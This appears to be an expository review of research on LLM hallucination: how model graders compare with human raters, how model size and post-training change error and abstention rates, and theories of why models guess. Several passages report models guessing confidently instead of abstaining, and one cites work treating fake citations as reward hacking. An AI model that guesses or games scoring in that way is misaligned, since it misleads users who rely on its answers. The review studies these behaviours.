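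The two annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or included a false specific detail. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is wrong. They accepted true details that the reference did not mention.

Seven language models graded the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to flag any claim that the reference did not support. Under the factual prompt, they had to flag contradictions and false details, but not penalise a claim merely because the reference left it out. The table gives five graders' rates for the 300 Mistral answers, calculated from the published differences. The human rate was 51%.

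| Grader | Rate, faithfulness prompt | Kappa | Rate, factual prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 59% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0.21 | 45% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.22 |

The hallucination rate for the same answers ranged from 13% to 99%, depending on the grader and the prompt. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had passed. These labels are false alarms only if the aim is to measure factuality, since GPT-5.4 arguably followed its instructions literally. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under both prompts, so a grader's strength does not determine how literally it applies a definition.

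A model grader's hallucination rate can also be close to the human rate when many of its labels are wrong, because false alarms and missed hallucinations partly cancel out. With the faithfulness prompt, Llama-3-8B gave a rate of 58%, fairly close to the human raters' 51%, but it made 65 false alarms and missed 43 hallucinations.

The false alarms were unevenly spread across models, which is the most important point for comparing them. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 98% of Mistral's sound answers, compared with 66% of Llama's and 68% of Gemma's. Mistral wrote longer answers, which probably contained more true details that were missing from the references. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers, the false-alarm rate fell from 53% to 23%. If a larger model adds more true detail than a small one, a grader with the wrong definition would therefore make the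 larger model look worse.

Older automatic methods did no better. A program that checks whether the reference logically implies the answer wrongly flagged over 90% of sound answers, and one that measures how much wording the answer shares with the reference missed about half of the hallucinations.

With the factual prompt, the best graders reached a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78 on the Llama and Gemma answers, not far below the 0.81 between the two people. However, the main labels come from one person, who could use AI tools to help check facts. A length limit also cut off more than a quarter of the answers mid-sentence. Valjakka and colleagues tested only short questions and small answering models, so graders might do worse on long answers with subtler mistakes.

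### Checking a grader against people

Graders do best when they only have to match an answer to a reference. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a summary of the expected answer. Two people independently labelled 100 examples and agreed with the grader on 95% and 96% of them, almost as often as they agreed with each other (97%). But the grader returned an empty label for 5% of all 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted those as "false", which could lower the measured accuracy by up to five points.

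A more capable model is not necessarily a better grader. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tested four models as graders against human labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched those labels more closely than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did.

How researchers ask people to check a grader also matters. In *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), professional fact-checking annotators reviewed a grader's marks and comments and found 89% of them acceptable. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people reviewed a grader's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts.

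The researchers treat the figures above 99% as only a limited check. Two of the annotators hardly ever objected to a verdict, and the third objected to different ones, so agreement among the three was close to what chance would produce. People who see a verdict before forming their own view may defer to it, so it is safer to have them label the claims before they see the grader's verdicts.

A model grader can also be tested on data that it helped to clean. *CAAFC* (2026) used language models to clean a set of test claims and then used the same models to fact-check those claims. The researchers recognised that this was circular, so they had three students compare the original evidence for the removed claims with new evidence from Google, without knowing which was which. This helps to test the cleaning, though students without training in the task may make some of the same mistakes as the models.

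#### Small rates in laboratories' reports

AI companies now report quite low error rates for some models, and false alarms can distort a low rate more than a high one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, its predecessor according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card.

Suppose the grading caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 2% of true ones for both models. The corrected rates would be 3.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 13.7% for o3, so the chart would understate the improvement. If the grading caught a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors than of o3's, the chart could overstate it. The difference would disappear only if the grading caught about 20% of gpt-5-thinking's errors and 80% of o3's. That is an extreme assumption, so the improvement is probably real. A human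 check of claims from both models would show how large it is if it reported missed errors and false alarms separately for each model, rather than a single agreement figure for both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on safety tests, that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because graders and datasets change over time. The same problem affects factuality scores. To compare an old model with a new one fairly, a company would need to grade both sets of answers with the same grader and check the grader's labels for each set.

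### What human labels are still needed for

People still have to decide what counts as a hallucination and write the grader's instructions accordingly. They also have to measure the grader's mistakes, which need not mean labelling every answer. Suppose a grader flags 12% of a model's 10,000 answers. Specialists label a random sample of 500 without seeing the grader's labels and find that 9% are wrong. In the same sample, the grader flagged 11%, two points too many. Subtracting the two points gives an estimate of 10% for the full set:

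0.12 + (0.09 − 0.11) = 0.10.

This method does not need separate estimates of *s* and *f*. If the specialists and the grader disagreed on 4% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points from the specialists' labels alone. The grader therefore helps, but its 10,000 labels add much less precision than 10,000 specialist labels would. The specialists would need to label a sample from each model, because a correction based on a small model's obvious errors may be wrong for a large model's plausible ones.

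Human raters should also check answers that the grader did not flag, because rechecking only the flagged ones would remove false alarms but never reveal the errors that the grader missed. Convincing errors deserve the most time, and the specialists who check them should be free to search more than one source.

People are also needed to find errors that nobody has recorded yet. Monperrus gave five model graders a list of false statements he had found about himself and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Even a perfect grader could not have used this list to find a new false statement. The best grader, Gemini 3 Pro, missed about one in eight of the listed statements that appeared and raised almost no false alarms. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, missed two thirds, and three quarters of the matches it reported were wrong.

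## Small and large models compared by human raters

An ideal test of whether size affects hallucination would take one family of models, change only the number of parameters, and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Few studies come close. The three best known date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so their rates are of historical interest only. Their results seem to conflict, but they are easier to reconcile once replies that gave no real answer are counted separately. LaMDA's replies became better supported as the model grew, while on TruthfulQA the largest models were generally the least truthful. A study in *Nature* found that larger models gave more right answers without giving fewer wrong ones.

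### LaMDA at three sizes

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated each model's groundedness after pre-training alone and again after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that people labelled or corrected. Fine-tuning also taught the models to use a search tool. The table gives groundedness and the share of all replies that made a claim without adequate support, which is calculated from the published groundedness and informativeness scores.

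| Parameters | Groundedness, pre-trained | Unsupported replies, pre-trained | Groundedness, fine-tuned with search | Unsupported replies, fine-tuned with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.0% | 36% | 53.0% | 37% |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 33% | 64.6% | 28% |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 30% | 73.2% | 23% |

Without fine-tuning, groundedness rose by 13 points from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure is based on roughly 500 replies that made claims, so the two-point rise from the small to the medium model could be due to chance, but the 11-point rise from the medium to the large model is unlikely to be. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. However, the share of all replies with unsupported claims fell by only six points, because the largest model also made claims more often (in 71% of its replies, compared with 65% for the smallest).

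The researchers write in their abstract that increasing model size alone improves quality but does less for factual grounding. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which sensibleness, specificity and interestingness each rose by only three to five points. Elsewhere they make the more defensible claim that increasing size alone left the model's groundedness far below that of people who could search.

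The largest model was also trained for 3 million steps, compared with about 500,000 for each of the other two, with the same amount of text per step. The main gain in groundedness before fine-tuning therefore came when size and training both increased. The models with 2 and 8 billion parameters had almost equal training, and their groundedness hardly differed before fine-tuning but differed by nearly 12 points after it. The larger of these two may have made better use of search results, although the experiment did not test this directly.

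Fine-tuning had a bigger effect than size. The 8-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning and search was better grounded than the 137-billion-parameter model with neither. In the largest model, fine-tuning for quality and safety without search raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%, and training the model to use search added another five points.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions on which larger models might do worse. Models learn from text in which people often repeat misconceptions. A larger model predicts this text better, so it may also reproduce the misconceptions better. Lin and colleagues call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, to provoke such errors.

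One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered, "You smash a mirror." The version with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

#### How people judged the answers

The researchers judged the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written each one. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for "mixed true/false". An answer counted as true if it scored at least 0.5. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer, so they rarely needed to search for new evidence.

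An answer was truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true, as did the smallest model's empty reply about the mirror. A model could score 100% by never answering, so Lin and colleagues judged separately whether each answer was informative. The table combines the two judgements for GPT-3. Its last column treats true but uninformative answers as if the model had not attempted the question.

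| Parameters | False | True and informative | True but uninformative | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| 1.3 billion | 68.1% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 78% |
| 6.7 billion | 76.4% | 19.3% | 4.3% | 80% |
| 175 billion | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 81% |

The share of truthful answers fell from 37% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest, but only because uninformative answers almost disappeared. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. Among answers that were either informative or false, about four in five were false at every model size. GPT-Neo/J, a similar family from other developers, shows much the same pattern: from its smallest version to its largest, the share of truthful answers fell from 44% to 27%, while the share that were both true and informative rose from 10% to 18%.

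Increasing the size of these models therefore made them give direct answers more often, but did not make the answers more reliable. This is still a poor result, because more knowledge should improve the answers to most kinds of question.

#### Did the choice of questions create the trend?

The obvious criticism is that the researchers used the largest GPT-3 model to select questions. They tested their first questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model, though they had learned from the first batch what tended to fool it. This filtering lowers the largest model's score, and it lowers smaller models' scores less if they fail on different questions.

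Judging by the published averages, selecting questions against the largest model seems to have affected the comparison. On the untested questions, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. On the selected questions, the score fell from 0.22 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 0.14 for the largest, so the decline between these two models came entirely from the selected questions. The slight rise on the untested questions could be due to chance, but the largest model did clearly worse than the smallest on those questions.

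Lin and colleagues give further evidence that selection alone does not explain the trend. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions. They then changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. The largest GPT-3 model answered "flying" when asked what broomsticks can be used for, but when asked about mops, it said that they clean floors. On the altered questions, truthfulness rose with size in every family. This is good evidence that the content of the questions caused the errors, rather than their grammar or style.

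#### What later training did to the trend

Instructions could change a model's truthfulness more than size did. When the researchers told the largest GPT-3 model to avoid common myths and say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its truthfulness rose from 20% to 58%. But the share of its answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so the instructions mainly replaced false answers with non-answers.

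Lin and colleagues describe three later model families that improved on the original ones: OpenAI's InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human preferences; Google DeepMind's Gopher, trained on more heavily filtered text; and an early Anthropic model. In all three, truthfulness began to rise again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the model showed the same downward trend as the original ones.

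The evidence for this reversal comes from a program-scored, multiple-choice version of the test, because outside groups had not paid people to judge models of every size. The improvement was also slow. A simple extrapolation gives InstructGPT a score of only 48% with 10<sup>20</sup> parameters, compared with 95% for people, although Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also found trends that reversed as models grew, and warned against using smaller models to predict how larger ones will behave.

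In more recent human ratings, misconceptions no longer appear to be an unusual weakness, even for small models. Valjakka and colleagues found hallucinations in 30.6% of the TruthfulQA answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, almost the same as the models' 30.3% rate on ordinary trivia. In 2021, the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo/J gave false answers to 73% of the TruthfulQA questions. The two studies used different labelling rules, and the newer models' training data may have included the questions, which had been public for years. Even so, such a large difference between models of similar size shows how much training methods can matter.

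### Zhou and colleagues: fewer non-answers, more errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The paper calls models "raw" if they have only been pre-trained and "shaped-up" if developers have also trained them to follow instructions or moderated their output.

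The models did five kinds of task. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered multiple-choice science questions and transformed text, for example by rewriting a timetable. The researchers put every question in 15 different wordings and sorted the answers into three outcomes:

- Correct: the model gave the right answer.
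- Avoidant: the model refused, hedged or produced something that was not an answer.
- Incorrect: the model gave a wrong answer.

A program used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers, so people did not rate the answers behind the main results. They did help build the difficulty scale and took part in a separate experiment on checking answers.

#### The difficulty scale

Difficulty is scored from 0 to 100 and estimates the percentage of average people who would fail, based on participants' expectations. For each task, the researchers looked for a simple property that tracked those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of times a sum requires carrying a digit. The anagram "efe" has a difficulty of 18, the anagram "ngiotuq" has 50, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has 35.

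The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be hard, but also failed on some easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users could rarely rely on them to decline tasks they could not do.

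#### Where the wrong answers came from

Larger models gave more correct answers, but they did not give fewer incorrect ones. Among raw models, incorrect answers increased considerably with the amount of computation used in training. Correct and incorrect answers could both increase because avoidant answers became rarer. In Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the result as "more correct, but also more incorrect".

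The guessing rate also rose sharply with scale. Zhou and colleagues call this behaviour "ultracrepidarian", a word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about.

The comparison is less fair to large models than it looks, because many avoidant answers from raw models were not deliberate. A raw model continues the text it is given, so it might follow a sum with another exercise instead of the answer. As models learned to answer in the right form, some of this unusable text became wrong answers. Unusable text is arguably better for users than a plausible error because it will not mislead them, but it is poor evidence that small models could detect which questions they would get wrong. Shaped-up models more often responded that they lacked the knowledge to answer, but not consistently enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

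#### Separating size from post-training

Size and post-training changed together in the GPT series, so their effects are hard to separate. Avoidance was much lower in text-davinci-003, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback, than in the smallest version of GPT-3, which had 350 million parameters and no post-training. OpenAI also made several post-trained versions with 175 billion parameters, and differences among those cannot come from size. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, but OpenAI did not disclose that model's size.

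Zhou and colleagues compared raw models with their shaped-up (post-trained) versions, using six pairs from BLOOM and three from LLaMA. The shaped-up versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Because the models in each pair had the same size and pre-training, this comparison is the study's clearest evidence that post-training affects how often a model guesses.

The evidence on size is less clear because the researchers plotted their results against training computation, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The LLaMA models differed in both, with between 1 and 2 trillion tokens of training text. BLOOM offers a better comparison because its raw models ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters but trained on nearly the same amount of text. However, the study's main trend combines the model families, so it is better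 evidence about scale in general than about the number of parameters alone.

#### Could people spot the errors?

In the checking experiment, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake was marking a wrong answer as correct. Participants made few such mistakes on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On other questions, the researchers found hardly any level of difficulty at which people could safely supervise the models. Participants often recognised that a question was hard but still accepted a wrong answer to it.

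According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much. Most participants were not experts, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists. The researchers analysed these mistakes by question difficulty rather than model size, so the experiment cannot show whether people miss more of a large model's errors, as they do when the wording is more confident.

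#### Replies to the study

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia called the study very well done but objected that sums, anagrams and distances between cities are especially hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. This is a fair criticism of the error rates. The choice of tasks also limits what the rates show about hallucination, because under some definitions a wrong sum is a reasoning error rather than a false statement of fact.

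Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought the conclusions probably still held for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built in a similar way, but not necessarily for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. He tried the paper's examples on an early version of o1 and saw a significant improvement on those GPT-4 had failed.

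Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples in which o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model still made errors on easy questions or attempted tasks beyond their ability. The models could nevertheless have improved a great deal, because hand-picked examples don't show how often a model fails. All three models are now outdated.

### How all three results can be true

The apparent conflict also arises with just two models, Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Opus. The table shows their SimpleQA scores on measures similar to those used in the three studies.

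| Measure | Haiku | Opus | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among attempts, similar to LaMDA's groundedness | 20.6% | 38.9% | Opus |
| Answers without a false statement, as in TruthfulQA | 80.4% | 63.1% | Haiku |
| Correct answers among all questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' study | 5.1% | 23.5% | Opus |
| Incorrect answers among all questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' study | 19.6% | 36.9% | Haiku |

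The results differ because the studies treat non-answers differently. LaMDA's groundedness metric excludes replies that make no claims. TruthfulQA counts a non-answer as a success, which favours small models that say little. Zhou and colleagues count non-answers separately, which shows that correct and incorrect answers can both increase as models grow.

The effect of model size also depends on the questions. LaMDA's conversations covered ordinary topics, on which a larger model is likely to know more true facts. TruthfulQA covers subjects on which the training text contains popular falsehoods, so learning that text better does not necessarily help. This explains why GPT-3's error rate on the TruthfulQA questions it attempted stayed near 80%, even though its truthfulness on the altered trivia questions improved with size. Many of Zhou and colleagues' tasks test calculation or the handling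 of letters and text, and performance on these does not necessarily change with size in the same way as factual recall.

### Few human-rated comparisons since 2024

Few recent studies appear to have used human raters to compare different sizes of model from the same family. The three models in Valjakka and colleagues' 2026 study came from different developers and were similar in size. Studies that compare sizes tend to rely on automatic scoring, and their results conflict.

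*C-FAITH* (2025), an automated test in Chinese, found that hallucination rates fell as models grew within both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) used detection models to check answers in many languages. The smaller Llama and Qwen models hallucinated more than the larger ones, but the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one, and the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly. The statistical tests used 15 estimates per model, from three versions of the detector and five sets of answers. This repetition reduces random variation but cannot remove an error that all three detectors share.

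*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist, which they should decline to explain. Larger Qwen 3 models generally did better at this up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated substantially more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also did badly, and in some cases the largest models were worse than the smallest. These results are compatible with those of *C-FAITH*, because more factual knowledge helps a model answer real questions but may not help it recognise an invented term.

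Other results also suggest that post-training can matter more than size when a model needs to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had only a limited effect on how well it recognised questions it should not answer. Post-training the 8-billion-parameter model generally improved this ability. Most of the improvement came from training on example answers and on preferences between answers, and a later stage of reinforcement learning reversed some of it. In *PhantomBench*, a medical version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. Specialist training had the opposite effect on Mistral models, so it does not reliably reduce hallucination.

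Without recent human labels, it is hard to tell whether larger models really behave differently from one family to another or whether automatic graders make different mistakes on their answers. People could test this by labelling a few hundred answers from each size of an openly available family, before and after post-training, without knowing which model wrote them. For now, the human evidence on model size comes mainly from models released in 2023 or earlier, so it cannot show how large the effect is in current chatbots.

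## Stored knowledge, guessing and model size

There is a simple argument that larger models should hallucinate less. It has three premises:

1. Larger models store more facts.
2. When a larger model lacks a fact, it guesses no more often than a smaller one would.
3. Both models face equally hard questions.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows because the overall error rate equals the guessing rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy). Extra knowledge raises accuracy, and guessing does not increase enough to cancel the gain.

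The conclusion can even survive some extra guessing. Let *A* be accuracy and *G* the guessing rate, with subscripts S and L for the small and large model. The large model has the lower overall error rate if

*G*<sub>L</sub> / *G*<sub>S</sub> < (1 − *A*<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>L</sub>).

If accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, the right-hand side is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, so errors fall unless the guessing rate rises by a third or more, for example from 45% to 60%. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Opus makes more errors than Claude 3 Haiku. Its higher accuracy could have offset a 24% increase in the guessing rate, but that rate more than doubled.

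### Do larger models store more facts?

When a model trained on ordinary text gets a fact wrong, it is hard to tell whether it never saw the fact, saw it but didn't retain it, or learned a falsehood. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*) removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. Given a subject and a relation, the model had to supply the object. Its answer counted as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair in the training data.

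The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a fixed set of facts, larger models and those trained for longer hallucinated less. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million facts, or one for roughly every 250 parameters in the largest model. Even after the longest training on that dataset, the largest model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen many times. Making it always choose its most probable continuation cut the rate to about 1.5%, but it then gave fewer of the right answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

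Adding facts to the training data raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of passes through the data were held fixed. With ordinary text, by contrast, more data usually improves a model's predictions. Hron and colleagues explain that each fact in their database appears only once and usually cannot be worked out from the others, so more data means more to memorise. Ordinary text repeats many facts in different words.

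Reducing the hallucination rate on facts in the training data to 5% required models about ten times larger than the standard recipe recommends for that amount of data. It also required at least 20 passes through the data, while developers typically make one or a few. The extra passes made the models worse at inferring facts they had not seen, and no model's hallucination rate on unseen facts fell below 50%.

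These results support the premise that larger models store more, provided that the amount to learn stays fixed. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which may contain more rare facts to learn. The experiment provides no evidence about guessing, because the models always had to produce an answer. The models were also tiny by today's standards, and Hron and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might do better on unseen facts.

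#### Rare facts

How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that language models have difficulty learning facts that do not appear several times in training, as Hron and colleagues recount. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, asked ChatGPT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to introduce 1,000 subjects of Wikipedia articles. Both models hallucinated least about the tenth of subjects that are mentioned most often in Wikipedia. All the subjects came from the 5,000 most frequently mentioned, so even the least common were hardly obscure, and the test probably understates how much difficulty models have with rare facts.

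The same paper introduced HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. GPT-4 split each answer into claims and judged them from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two model families, Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat. In both families, the larger version had a lower hallucination rate in all five fields, but the share of answers with a hallucination fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points. They call the larger models' rates "much lower", which seems to overstate the difference. Both families improved least in general knowledge, where Li and colleagues had picked questions that ChatGPT was likely to get wrong.

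More training text did not reliably reduce hallucination either. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2, saved as its training text grew from 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. Scores on general tests improved steadily, but the hallucination rate fluctuated, falling overall in biomedicine, science and general knowledge but not in finance or education. All these models are now old. GPT-4, which checked the answers, would also have missed any errors it shared with the models.

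#### Are a larger model's errors harder to detect?

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, models that label an answer as hallucinated or not, and concluded that the remaining hallucinations of larger models are harder to detect. They compared detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinations that it flags.

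Contrary to their claim, this measure depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.50 if half the answers are hallucinations and about 0.05 if 5% are. A better detector's precision also falls when hallucinations are rare, as a human rater's does. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 5% of correct answers, 94% of its flags are right for a model that hallucinates half the time, but only 46% are right for one that hallucinates 5% of the time.

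The larger models' errors may be subtler, but this comparison cannot show it. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance strongly affected their detectors and that they did not directly adjust for it. Testing each detector on the same proportion of hallucinations would be fairer. The low precision would still be a practical problem, since anyone checking the large model's flagged answers would spend half their time on false alarms.

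### Facts missing from the training text

A larger model cannot store what its training text does not contain. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model will make errors about such facts even if every statement in the text is true. They relate writing a true statement to an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

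error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*,

where *m* is the share of statements that the model misclassifies, |*V*| the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. The last term, *δ*, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid with how often those statements occur in real text. It is small if the model imitates the text well.

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |*V*| / |*E*| is about 0.003 if one ignores abstentions. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements and *δ* is 0.01, at least 19% of the birthdays it states will be wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, but spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so *m* is low for spelling and spelling mistakes are rare.

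A simpler result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Kalai and colleagues set out the reasoning in a supplement, using an old statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate to estimate how many facts are missing from the text. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The chance that the next mention from the same source would concern somebody new is then about 20%. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for new people about as often, and it will nearly always get the date wrong.

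The number of facts that appear once therefore helps estimate how many are missing from the text. The model won't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, though Hron and colleagues' results suggest that it will fail to retain many of them. By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear repeatedly in the text.

The number of parameters does not appear in either result. A larger model may classify statements better where there is a pattern to learn, but a model of any size cannot learn an unlisted birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

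These lower limits do not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model imitates the training text very badly, so *δ* is large and the formula allows an error rate of zero. Post-training can move a model partway toward this behavior by teaching it to abstain.

### Do larger models guess more?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so much after post-training because accuracy scores reward guessing. They reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark answers simply as right or wrong. A few specialist hallucination tests therefore have little influence on which models developers release.

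Telling models the penalty for an error was not enough to stop them guessing too much. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard of answering twice when the stated rule was equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer. They would have scored higher by never answering. All four come from leading developers, so high capability does not guarantee good judgement about when to abstain.

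Guessing might vary with model size because, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, it may be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The same could be true of facts. A model that has never encountered a novelist has little basis for guessing her year of birth, while one that has learned her nationality and roughly when she wrote can produce a plausible year. That guess would be right more often than chance, so accuracy scoring would reward it.

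This argument suggests that small models can abstain well, but it is not evidence that they usually do. Small models differed widely in a study of bacteria, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. Researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and told them to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, correctly declined 99.5% of the time and the full GPT-5 97.5%, a difference of about four names that could easily be chance. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters declined only 8% of the time.

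Larger models also seem to be better at judging their own answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Hron and colleagues note that the same work found weaker calibration on rare subjects, where it would be most useful. A model with a good internal estimate of its chances of being right may also still answer when they are low, if its post-training rewarded answering.

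### Objections to the incentive explanation

Training can make a model more or less likely to produce "I don't know", which is a series of tokens like any other answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although both produce text one token at a time. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model cannot be guessing in preference to abstaining, because it never chooses between the two and only computes the next token. This is a fair reason not to take the word "guess" too literally, but it does not undermine the claim that training affects abstention.

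*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a more serious criticism, which is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and bad incentives, but don't separate them in an experiment. The study proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest replies to them differ.

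Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment does not show how much of current models' guessing comes from accuracy scoring. Training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing their guessing rates would test this directly.

The theory also relies on narrow assumptions about truth. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training text contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only if it said something absent from Wikipedia. The later version allows for falsehoods in principle but assumes that the training text has none, so it does not cover the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect error rates to be higher when the training text contains mistakes.

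Some researchers think that retraining cannot solve the problem. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct output. Declining to answer would presumably count as a mismatch, so the proof is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' view that a model can avoid false statements that way.

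### Size and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is useful here because Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the guessing rate separately and gives models no search tool. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, it also plots both measures against the number of parameters. When the test launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but that larger models did not consistently have lower guessing rates and size alone could not predict the net score.

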